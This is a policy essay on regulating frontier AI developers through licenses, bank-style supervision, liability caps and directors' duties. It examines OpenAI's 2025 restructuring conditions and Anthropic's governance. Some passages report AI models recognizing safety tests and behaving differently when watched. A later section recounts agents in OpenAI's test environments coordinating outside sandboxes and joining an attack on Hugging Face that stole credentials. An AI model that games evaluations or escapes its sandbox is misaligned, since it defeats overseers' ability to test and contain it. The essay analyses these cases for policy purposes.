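A license to release models, like the one in the MONITOR Act, does not cover a model that the developer keeps for itself. The developer might use such a model to trade on financial markets, protect its own computers or help build the next model. In the last case, a flaw in the model could carry over into its successors before anyone outside the company had seen any of them.

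Some dangers come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, one a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, the other much weaker but trained on that knowledge. Each might look tolerable when tested separately, but someone inside the company could use them together. Other dangers have little to do with any model's properties. A foreign government could steal a research secret, a saboteur could get a job on the security team, or the company could quietly abolish its own safety committee.

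A company license covers a developer's internal work only if its conditions do. If the conditions concerned only releases, internal work would be as free as before. The advantage of licensing the company is that officials can ask about internal work without first deciding what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest one arrangement in which developers would report at regular intervals on major new abilities in anything they were training, storing or using, and would also report any major decision that seriously raised the risk of severe harm.

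Reports alone would not stop anything. The SAFE Act draft goes further by having government evaluators test a model before the company uses it internally. Testing every experimental version would be a heavy burden, since a developer may produce hundreds. A workable rule would probably apply only when a model gets access to something important, such as the company's security systems or the training of its successor.

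### Could developers just ignore the law?

In June 2023 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers would train models without a license and that governments would struggle to catch them. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen by a factor of 44. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, had cost less than $1 million to train, on 384 chips running for 60 days. Finding every project of that size would require draconian surveillance of data centers. They thought that even a license limited to the most powerful models would delay malicious developers by a few years at most.

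They were right that any fixed ability gets cheaper to reach. But the cost of reaching the frontier has gone up, and the developers that most worry Congress in 2026 are well-known companies with offices, investors and millions of customers. In June the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market without any new surveillance. A license can therefore control who builds the most capable models first, but not who can copy them later. A delay of a year or two could still be valuable if hospitals and power companies used it to fix the flaws a new model can find.

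Kapoor and Narayanan also warned that licensing would concentrate the market. Frontier AI development became concentrated without licensing, but an expensive license could still protect established developers from new competitors. This is a good reason to exempt small firms.

Foreign developers are a bigger gap, because one of them could publish a model that American officials would have blocked. But countries do not always compete to have the weakest rules. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that Europe once regulated drugs less strictly than the United States and then moved toward the American standard.

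### Who would watch the developers?

Wills thinks bank-style supervision suits AI because officials do not yet know what rules to write. Supervisors could begin by collecting information and spreading good safety practices among developers. They would interview employees at every level and observe internal meetings, and they could demand changes to a dangerous model. They could also influence who got access first, so that institutions critical to safety had time to prepare.

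Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, supports supervision only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could succeed. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The last is the least certain, since supervisors would be judging systems that even their developers do not fully understand.

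Wills concedes that supervisors may become too friendly to the companies, which know more and pay much better. Wills proposes recruiting people who want to serve the public and to have real power over important decisions. That will attract some good people, but they may still hope for a job at a developer later. Bank and nuclear regulators have developed further protections, such as moving supervisors to a different company every few years, making them wait before they join a company they oversaw, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. Rotation has a drawback in AI, because a supervisor who has spent three years learning one developer's systems must start again at another.

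Another risk is that the supervisors' duties will keep growing. Wills would limit them to the most serious dangers and leave other problems to other regulators. Politicians may not keep to that limit, and Jayapal's framework already combines catastrophic risk with privacy, jobs and union representation.

Supervisors with access to secret models would also attract spies and hackers. Wills asks for strong security, which could include having supervisors examine a model on the developer's premises without taking a copy.

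Wills's reply on arbitrary power is less convincing. It relies on careful design and good hiring, but bank regulators with impressive credentials still used a vague idea of reputation risk to press banks about their customers. Requiring regulators to give written reasons and allowing quick appeals would help more.

The cost would be modest. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of 20 at eight AI developers would require 160 people. Thomas expects each engineer to cost $1 million a year, so the total would be $160 million a year. If each developer spent only $1 billion on research, the minimum for coverage under Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule, the teams would cost 2% of the developers' combined research budgets. The developers could pay for them through fees, as banks do.

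Finding 160 suitable people would be harder. The government has struggled with much simpler tasks, such as listing its own uses of AI. After a 2020 executive order required agencies to publish inventories, at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so. Customs and Border Protection initially left out its face-scanning system.

### What can a safety test measure?

Two competent accountants will usually calculate the same capital ratio for the same bank, although Silicon Valley Bank's ratio did not reflect its losses on bonds. Evaluations of AI models depend more on judgment, because competent evaluators can give the same model the same questions about biological weapons and still disagree about how much help is too much.

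Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a company must test a product and the regulator can veto the next step based on the results. The veto gives the company a reason to test more than it otherwise would and to stay on good terms with the regulator, because it will need approval for its next product too.

This works well for drugs for several reasons. The regulator can identify the product, a particular molecule, and the company responsible for it. It can tell whether trials are taking place, and companies would find it difficult to market a new drug in secret. Researchers also know many of the harms to look for. Liver damage, for example, has standard measurements, and a large enough trial can show how often a drug causes it.

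Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. There are few developers, and their largest training runs need data centers that are hard to hide. But customers can retrain a model or connect it to other software, so the product that causes harm may differ from the one that officials approved. The list of possible harms is also open-ended. Experts test models by trying to provoke bad behavior, and Carpenter and Ezell compare these tests to the stress tests that regulators run on financial companies. Both kinds of test are biased toward disasters that people have already imagined. Before 2008, for example, American stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

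Current evaluations are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. A model that breaks into a copy of a hospital's network clearly has that ability, but if it fails, someone with better tools or more patience might still get it to succeed. Measuring how a model will behave when nobody is testing it is even harder.

A model that never misbehaves in testing may still misbehave often once it is in use. Suppose evaluators put a model in 10,000 situations where it could misbehave, and it never does. By a standard statistical rule, after n independent trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n, which here is 0.03%. If the model meets a million similar situations a day in use, the test result is still compatible with up to 300 failures a day.

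Suppose the model recognizes 80% of the tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 2,000 are informative about ordinary use, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which allows up to 1,500 failures a day. Evaluators would not normally know what share the model recognized, so they could not make this correction. If it recognized every test, they could learn nothing from 10,000 perfect results about how it behaves elsewhere.

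Carpenter and Ezell raised this possibility in 2024, and models do now recognize some tests. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced messages telling outside evaluators that it thought they were testing it. Researchers can make tests more realistic or study a model's internal workings, but neither method yet gives regulators a measure comparable to a bank's capital ratio.

This is another argument for supervision. Supervisors inside a company could read records of the model doing real work, which it is less likely to mistake for a test, and compare them with the test results the company submitted.

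Some experts would start with measures short of licensing. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that turning a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities" into a workable test requires value judgments and may not be technically possible. It recommends incident reports and outside audits under government oversight, partly because the government would not have to expand its own capacity drastically. Both would be useful under almost any regime, but incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, which is too late for the worst risks.

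Relying on companies to do more tests after release is risky. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

The FDA acquired reliable tests and a veto over new drugs gradually. A 1906 law let federal officials inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but review before sale came only in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that new drugs worked until 1962. Medical statistics improved over the same period. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulators could learn in a similar way, though they accept that a catastrophe might happen before regulators have had time to do so.

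Crossing a capital threshold forces officials to act, and a law could meanwhile copy that feature for AI. If a model demonstrated a listed ability, such as taking over a well-defended network without human help, the developer would have to restrict it until supervisors accepted its safeguards. A model that showed no listed ability would not be certified as safe. The rule would use tests to show that a model has an ability, which is what they do best. But it would also give developers a reason to make their own tests less likely to reveal these abilities, so supervisors would need to run some tests themselves.

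### What would developers get in return?

A government that can forbid an activity does not have to reward companies for accepting conditions on it. Airlines follow safety rules largely because they cannot fly without a certificate. But offering developers a benefit could win votes in Congress, and the government could then penalize a developer by withdrawing the benefit instead of shutting down its whole business.

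Capped liability is the closest match to deposit insurance. Since 1957 the Price–Anderson Act has limited what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. Each power plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the operators of every large reactor in the country pay up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress would decide how to cover anything beyond that.

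A similar cap could make an AI developer less careful. Suppose a delay costs the developer $300 million and reduces the chance of a $50 billion accident from 2% to 1%. With full liability, the delay saves the developer an average of $500 million (1% of $50 billion), so it is worth the cost. With a $10 billion cap, the delay saves only $100 million, so the developer doesn't delay. A company worth $20 billion might not delay even without a cap, because it couldn't pay more than it had. The cap would therefore reduce caution most at the largest developers, which could afford to pay for a very big accident.

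If eight developers split the $10 billion equally, each would want supervisors to examine the other seven. But a careless developer would pay only $1.25 billion for its own accident, and the delay would save it only $12.5 million on average. A better design would make the developer at fault pay a large first share before the others contributed. The license conditions would still have to require some of the precautions that developers would have taken under full liability.

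Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree on whether AI regulation should replace lawsuits or make use of them. Under one milder option, developers would volunteer for oversight by government-authorized private bodies and in exchange get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. That protection would be easier to justify than a general cap on liability, because a developer has less control over a criminal customer than over its own tests. But it would still give developers less reason to look for criminal customers.

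Congress could also offer an exemption from state AI laws, which would be valuable to a company that sells in all 50 states. The exemption need not make developers less cautious if the federal rules are at least as strict and already work. In banking, the OCC declared in January 2004 that many state laws, including laws against predatory lending, did not apply to national banks. Congress narrowed that exemption in 2010, after the mortgage crisis. An AI law could avoid the same gap in protection by keeping each state rule in force until federal supervisors had begun enforcing an equivalent.

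Public contracts are the simplest benefit to offer and withdraw, and OpenAI's blueprint already suggests using them. They would have little effect on a developer that earned most of its money from private customers. They could also make a developer harder to punish, because government offices would rely on its models.

A utility's exclusive franchise would be the most generous reward but the worst fit, because AI developers compete and customers benefit when they do. One argument for it concerns safety. In 1990 the economist Michael Keeley found that American banks with more market power held more capital and were less likely to default, apparently because they had a valuable charter to protect. Having fewer rivals might likewise put an AI developer under less pressure to rush. But a license that binds every competitor can reduce that pressure without giving anyone a monopoly.

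### Would the government really shut a developer down?

In their 2025 article, *Private Profits and Public Business*, Kovvali and Macey argue that governments often cannot carry out threats against companies they depend on. Before the Pentagon orders a new weapon, it can choose among bidders. A few years later, only the winner has the right factories and expertise, so the Pentagon usually pays for cost overruns. The company can foresee this, so it has less reason to control its costs. Even a capable agency is in a weak position when it has only one supplier.

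The same problem can undo a punishment after the government has imposed it. Duke Energy, an electric company, paid a fine of more than $100 million after coal ash and wastewater containing lead, mercury and arsenic spilled into the Dan River. Regulators then let the company recover a substantial part of its cleanup costs and earn a return on some of them.

Kovvali and Macey's examples come from electricity, defense, finance and drugs. Their argument would apply to AI if hospitals, banks and government departments came to rely on one developer. Suppose that developer ignores a safety order, and letting the company stay open carries a 5% chance of a $200 billion disaster, an expected cost of $10 billion. If closing it would cost its customers $30 billion in lost work, officials who compare the two figures will let it stay open. The developer can do the same calculation in advance, so the threat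 of closure will not deter it much.

A smaller threat, to block only the developer's next model, may be more believable. If that model accounts for $8 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm, and waiting for it would cost customers only $2 billion because they don't depend on it yet, officials have good reason to block it. The threat would also draw on an incentive that Carpenter and Ezell describe in the drug industry, where companies make much of their profit from new products and so have strong reason not to antagonize the regulator.

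In June 2026, the government held back models without closing Anthropic or OpenAI, which fits this pattern. The 19 days without Mythos and Fable are weak evidence of what would happen if a major developer shut down permanently.

Banks are easier to close than AI developers because another bank can take over their deposits, and the insurance fund covers any gap. A receiver for an AI developer could probably keep its existing models running for a while without most of the researchers who were building the next one. But the receiver would still have to pay for computing power, and no fund exists to cover that. Key engineers might leave within days. Selling the models to a rival would leave the country with one fewer developer and make the remaining ones harder to discipline. If the model itself was dangerous, the receiver would have to switch it off, and customers would lose the service anyway.

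Preparation would make the threat of closure more believable. The largest banks must write "living wills" that explain how regulators could wind them up. An AI charter could require a similar plan covering who would hold the models, which services would continue and how critical customers would switch suppliers. Developers could pay into a fund that would keep approved models running for 90 days. The government could also avoid relying on a single developer for any essential task.

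Kovvali and Macey suggest letting the government fire managers who behave badly, as another way to punish a company without closing it or cutting off its customers. They acknowledge that this could make good executives harder to recruit and give companies a stronger reason to win over their regulators. Bank regulators already have such a power but seldom use it against top executives, so an AI law would need to grant the power and make it easier to use.

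The Constitution also affects which threats are practical. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that a licensing law must clearly define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. If the developer acquires that interest only on approval, officials could probably refuse a new model with fewer procedural steps than they would need to withdraw an old one. This would be another reason to focus enforcement on the next model, provided that the law also let officials suspend an existing one in an emergency.

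### The analogy, feature by feature

| Feature | Where it exists now | Fit for AI developers | Main problem or change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| License attached to the company | Banks | Good | Conditions must cover internal use, and smaller firms may catch up |
| Continuous supervision | Banks | Good | Hiring experts and keeping them independent |
| Numerical safety threshold | Banks | Poor | Tests can reveal a danger but cannot rule one out |
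| Government guarantee | Banks | Poor | A liability cap would weaken caution at the largest developers |
| Exclusive franchise | Utilities | Poor | It would end useful competition |
| Price control and duty to serve | Utilities | Poor for safety | A duty to serve could begin only after safety approval |
| Receivership | Banks | Partial | Needs a wind-down plan, a fund and alternative suppliers |
| Blocking the next step | Banks, for mergers and new branches | Good | Officials must be able to see the next model coming |
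| Removing managers | Banks | Good | Regulators must be willing to use it against senior people |

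## Do public duties on directors add anything once a license compels restraint?

A public duty on directors adds something once a license compels restraint, but less than its supporters hope. Directors must already obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, so a license that binds every developer restrains profit-seeking boards too. A duty to the public matters mainly when a company discovers a danger that no rule covers yet. In AI, the conditions that Delaware and California placed on OpenAI in October 2025 come closest to such a duty, but they bind only OpenAI.

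### Directors must already obey the law

Delaware courts consider a director disloyal to the company for knowingly having it break the law, even if the stockholders profit. If a license forbids the release of an untested model, even a board that cares only about the share price must have the model tested before releasing it.

Directors also have a limited duty to look for lawbreaking they don't yet know about. *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996) concerned a health-care company that the government had investigated for four years over its employees' alleged violations. Stockholders argued that the board should have caught the problem. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to such problems, but that only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight makes them liable. He thought this might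 be the hardest claim to win in corporate law. The Delaware Supreme Court later adopted his standard in a case about AmSouth, a bank.

The coal company Massey Energy tested the standard about as severely as any company could. In 2005 its chief executive, Don Blankenship, told mine superintendents to ignore anyone who asked them to do anything but "run coal". The company pleaded guilty to criminal safety charges in 2008, after a fire killed two miners. Employees sounded an alarm when inspectors were on their way, and federal investigators concluded that Massey kept two sets of books, one of which hid safety violations. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people.

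Stockholders sued the directors and executives. In *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, Bouchard agreed that their allegations would support a claim under the *Caremark* standard, but he dismissed the case because the right to sue on Massey's behalf had passed to Alpha, another coal company, which bought Massey in 2011. Stockholders who give up their shares in a merger normally lose that right. The suit sought to recover Massey's own losses, such as fines, so winning it would not have compensated the miners' families anyway. Prosecutors did convict several executives, including Blankenship, who had left with about $12 million in severance.

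Massey is good evidence that a second duty can be redundant. The law already required its directors to put safety rules ahead of profit. The board also had a safety committee, created under a 2008 settlement with stockholders, that was supposed to report every quarter. A duty to the public would have repeated a requirement that the directors were allegedly failing to meet.

But the mandate also failed. Federal inspectors issued 515 citations and orders at Upper Big Branch in 2009, with penalties of $897,325, or about $1,700 each. They also suspended work there 48 times that year, and the mine kept reopening. Congress would have done more good by making the existing rules expensive to break than by adding a duty for directors.

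### Would a public duty make things worse?

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, go further and argue that public-spirited duties can do harm. They want to protect stakeholders (employees, customers, communities and everyone else a company affects besides its stockholders) with laws, regulations and taxes, and they think that asking corporate leaders to do it voluntarily will fail.

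Their main evidence concerns incentives. Stockholders, unlike other stakeholders, can vote directors out, and executives' pay depends mostly on financial results. Bebchuk and Tallarita studied 20 companies whose chief executives sat on the board of the Business Roundtable, an association that promised in 2019 to run companies for the benefit of all stakeholders. On average, 91% of these executives' pay depended on performance. Only three of the companies tied the chief executive's bonus to a measured result for stakeholders. At Marriott, one of the three, employees' satisfaction determined 1% of the chief executive's pay and guests' satisfaction 2%.

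They also think the promise of better-behaved boards can delay regulation, because legislators who believe companies will look after the public see less need for a law. This argument is weaker once Congress has passed a licensing law, but it would apply again whenever regulators wanted to tighten the rules, since developers could say their directors already had a duty to deal with new dangers.

They also object that directors who owe duties to both stockholders and the public may be accountable to neither. Suppose a developer's new model is a year late because managers chose a bad design. A board that serves only stockholders has to explain the failure to them, but a board that also serves the public can claim it was being careful. If that board then rushes out the next model, it can tell the public it had to keep the company alive.

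Bebchuk and Tallarita make a persuasive case against duties that depend entirely on directors' goodwill. Their evidence on incentives is less relevant to a duty backed by a penalty, because a director who might be fined or banned has a selfish reason to care about the public. Directors would still serve two masters, shareholders and the public, but a law can reduce this problem by limiting the duty to safety decisions.

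### What the rules miss

The best argument for a public duty is that managers learn about new risks before regulators do. In *Controlling Systemic Risk Through Corporate Governance*, Schwarcz notes that updating detailed rules costs money and gives politicians a chance to interfere at every step.

Schwarcz was writing about banks and similar firms, but AI changes faster than banking, and a license would leave much to the developer's discretion. The rules might require certain tests, for example, without specifying how hard the developer must look for other problems or how worrying a result must be before the developer must report it to the regulator.

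The argument is weaker for outside directors than for managers. An outside director may visit a few times a year and see only the slides executives prepared. A duty on the board is useful only if information reaches the board, so any such duty should probably cover senior executives too.

### A hazard nobody listed

A duty on directors could make a difference when a model poses a danger that the license doesn't cover. Suppose a license requires tests for three dangers: help with biological weapons, hacking, and escape from human control. Lab A's new model passes all of them. Three weeks before launch, two of its engineers simulate what will happen when thousands of hospitals use copies of the model to order supplies. In the simulation, every copy orders three months' stock at the first hint of an anesthetic shortage, and the country runs out within a day. Each copy acts sensibly for its own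 hospital, and none of the required tests covers the problem they cause together.

Fixing the model would take four months. The engineers estimate a 5% chance of a serious shortage during that time and put the harm to patients at $20 billion, for an expected harm of $1 billion. A shortage would cost Lab A $2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, for an expected cost of $100 million. Waiting would cost Lab A $400 million if Lab B launched a rival model first, but only $150 million if Lab B had to wait too. Lab B's model has the same flaw, and nobody there has looked for it.

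Under a license alone, a board that serves only stockholders compares $100 million with $400 million and launches. It has broken no rule, so *Caremark* is irrelevant. It also has no reason to tell the regulator, because A would lose $150 million if the regulator held back both labs. But if the lawsuits would cost A $4 billion, its expected loss from launching would be $200 million, and even the stockholders would want the board to tell the regulator. Making companies pay for more of the harm they cause can therefore partly substitute for a public duty.

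Now suppose there is no license, but Lab A's directors have a duty to put the public first. They would give up $400 million to spare patients $1 billion of expected harm. But if A waits, its hospitals will buy from B, and B's copies will hoard too. A's board might conclude that launching with a prominent warning would be better for patients than leaving the market to B. The board's best move is probably to publish the simulation and hope that hospitals and B take it seriously.

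In the last version, both labs need a license that requires directors to tell the regulator about any serious danger to the public, listed or not, and to hold the model until the regulator replies. A's board reports the simulation. The regulator runs it on B's model, finds the same flaw and makes both labs wait. The delay costs the labs $300 million in total, much less than the $1 billion of expected harm it prevents.

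| | Lab A | Lab B | A's expected cost | Expected harm to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License alone | Launches | Launches | $100m | $1bn |
| Duty at A alone | Waits | Launches | $400m | About $1bn |
| License and duty | Reports and waits | Waits on the regulator's order | $150m | Close to zero |

A skeptic might object that Congress could add a rule requiring companies to report unlisted dangers, without changing directors' duties. The regular reports that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest already come close to this. In the hospital case, such a rule would achieve most of the benefit.

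A reporting rule is less effective at making a lab look for dangers. If a lab has to report only what it finds, a profit-minded board has a reason to cancel a simulation that might reveal a danger, or to call the result preliminary. Directors who were personally answerable for ignoring a warning would have less reason to do either. A public duty on directors therefore adds fairly little, but it does so when the regulator may have no other way to learn about the danger. The duty's value also depends on the regulator having the power to block a model that has passed every listed test.

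### How to write the duty

A duty to weigh the public interest is broad but easy to satisfy. Under the FDIC's abandoned proposal that bank boards "consider" the public, for example, a board could have complied by holding a discussion. A duty to avoid a stated harm, like Schwarcz's public governance duty, gives a court something definite to check. But the statute may leave out some harms, as the license tests left out hoarding.

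Defining the harm by its outcome instead of its cause would help. For example, the law could bar directors from approving a release that they know carries a serious risk of killing more than 50 people. That would cover biological weapons, drug shortages and dangers that nobody has imagined. Anthropic's draft bill from October uses a similar threshold for the government's power to block models, but limits it to three causes, so the bill would not cover a model whose hoarding caused deaths.

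Lawmakers would also have to decide who can enforce the duty. The regulator knows the most and can act before anyone gets hurt, but it may have approved the model, and a case against the directors would then draw attention to its mistake. A state attorney general doesn't have that problem, though the office also handles everything from consumer fraud to pollution and is unlikely to employ many AI experts. Stockholders are a poor choice, since Massey's stockholders lost their case because of a merger that had nothing to do with the merits of their claims.

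Victims have the strongest motive to sue, but they can sue only after the harm and would struggle to find out what the board knew. In the hospital case, a patient would have to show whose copies emptied the shelves. Thousands of such suits could also deter directors from making reasonable decisions. It seems better to let victims seek compensation from the company, which has far more money than its directors, and to leave cases against individual directors to the regulator. An attorney general could step in if the regulator did nothing for several months.

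The standard of fault matters just as much. Suppose Lab A's engineers told the head of product about the simulation, who never told the board. Under *Caremark*, the directors would not be liable if they had made a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system. Under an ordinary negligence standard, a court would ask whether a careful board would have found out, and after a disaster it will often seem that it would have.

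Schwarcz favors judging how directors reached their decision. He would also adjust the business judgment rule, because managers have a conflict of interest when the firm gains from a risk to the public. For an AI developer, a process standard could require directors to read every written objection from the safety staff, hear from the objectors without their managers in the room, and record why they went ahead. A bad board could follow these steps and learn nothing. Still, managers would find it harder to suppress a warning if staff knew they could take it to the board.

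Finally, a penalty does little to deter a director if somebody else pays it. Large companies usually buy insurance for their directors and promise to reimburse many of their legal costs (indemnity). Delaware also lets a company's charter excuse directors from damages for carelessness. If all these protections applied to the new duty, a careless director could breach it at no personal cost, while the stockholders paid the insurance premiums.

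Schwarcz's model statute would let insurance cover most of what a director owed. An AI law could be stricter and let insurance cover legal fees but not fines. Britain's financial regulators already forbid firms to pay or insure against fines that the regulators impose on individuals. A ban from the industry would be even harder to offset, because insurance cannot restore a director's career.

### The conditions on OpenAI

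OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have removed its business from the nonprofit's control. Because OpenAI was a Delaware charity with assets in California, the attorneys general of both states could review the plan. They decided not to object after OpenAI accepted about 20 conditions, which kept the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation that runs the business.

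The strongest condition in the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the new company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". On paper, this frees their decisions on these issues from the conflict between stockholders' interests and the mission that directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation face.

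The nonprofit also has a Safety and Security Committee, with a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, so it could have stopped the hoarding model. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend board meetings and see the same information as the directors.

Enforcement doesn't depend on stockholders. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are "all of humanity". The California memorandum provides for regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and sends disputes to a court in San Francisco. It also requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain major changes, such as a new mission for the company.

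The arrangement has some weaknesses. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, notes that almost all the same people sit on both boards. Stockholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though stockholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in a year. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to favor speed.

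OpenAI's mission also permits a quick release. A director who sincerely believes that humanity will be better off if OpenAI builds AGI first can support one without considering stockholders at all.

### What the committee has done since

Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the committee, told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had. He would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

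In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two delays, and that its requests for more data had held up other models, as Not For Private Gain (2026) reports. The company hadn't resisted. This partly answers Weissman, but the public doesn't know which models were delayed or when. Some of the delays may have come before the 2025 conditions, since OpenAI had already made the committee independent in 2024.

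The most serious test came that summer. From May, AI agents in OpenAI's supposedly isolated test environments left each other messages on an improvised board. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, stealing credentials and copying private code.

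Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission. The attack is weak evidence of noncompliance, because staff can misjudge a danger without thinking about profit, and the directors may not have known. It is better evidence of a gap in the design, since a strict duty on directors does little about a decision they never hear about. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings, and the coalition found no sign that the committee's part-time members had dedicated staff. California's attorney general is investigating the incident, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*.

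OpenAI has since become more cautious, at least visibly. In September the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so the nonprofit now has two directors who are not also directors of the company, as the agreements required. Later that month, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). This shows that a developer can give up a launch in a competitive market, but not that the duty was the reason. Managers may have made the decision themselves, and after the Hugging Face attack they had plenty of selfish reasons to avoid another scandal.

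The conditions apply only to OpenAI. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI had started as a charity and needed to restructure. Google and Meta have always been ordinary businesses, so no state can use charity law to impose the same terms on them. OpenAI is in the same position as Lab A with a duty and no license, because a rival can still launch while OpenAI waits.

### Anthropic's self-chosen structure

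Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, designed its own constraints. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation without OpenAI's special rule, so its directors must weigh stockholders' returns even in decisions about safety. Under a plan Anthropic published in 2023, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, would gain the power to elect most of the board. But a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without its members' consent.

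Anthropic's directors therefore have more freedom than OpenAI's to put money ahead of safety, and no attorney general has a comparable agreement to enforce. A trust that picks directors may still influence the board more than a rule about what directors should think. Because its members are financially independent of the company, the trust also avoids some of the conflict created by OpenAI's overlapping boards.

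Listing the shares makes it much easier to sue over how directors balance competing interests. Suing requires a 2% stake before a listing, which is $20 billion of stock at a company worth $1 trillion, but only $2 million of stock afterwards. Far more investors can now sue Anthropic's directors, but many of them would presumably complain that the board had been too careful. OpenAI may go public too, and Not For Private Gain calls on it to confirm that the nonprofit and its safety committee would keep their powers.

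### The designs compared

The table below applies the three-part test to the main designs.

| Design | Binds every competitor? | Changes directors' duties? | Sanction for breaching the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| License with testing rules only | Yes | No | None, because there is no new duty |
| Public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic | No | Yes, a duty to balance | Weak: stockholder suits |
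| 2025 conditions on OpenAI | No | Yes, mission only on safety | Yes: action by attorneys general |
| English water licenses | Yes, within the industry | Slightly | Fines on the company |
| National AI Charter Act framework | Yes | Only indirectly, as published | Mainly on the company |
| Schwarcz's duty, extended to AI | Yes, if it covers all frontier developers | Yes | Yes, but small |
| License with a personal duty to report and avoid stated harms | Yes | Yes | Yes: uninsured fines and bans |

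The last design passes the test, but it would fit some developers better than others. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic spend much of their time on AI. Google's AI laboratory belongs to Alphabet, whose directors also oversee a search engine, a video site and a self-driving car company, and may spend half an hour on a new model. Congress could require such a company to put its AI work in a subsidiary with its own board. But under Delaware law, the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary normally run it for the benefit of its parent, so the license would have to override that rule for safety decisions. The license could also make the executive in charge of the models personally responsible, as Britain does with bankers.
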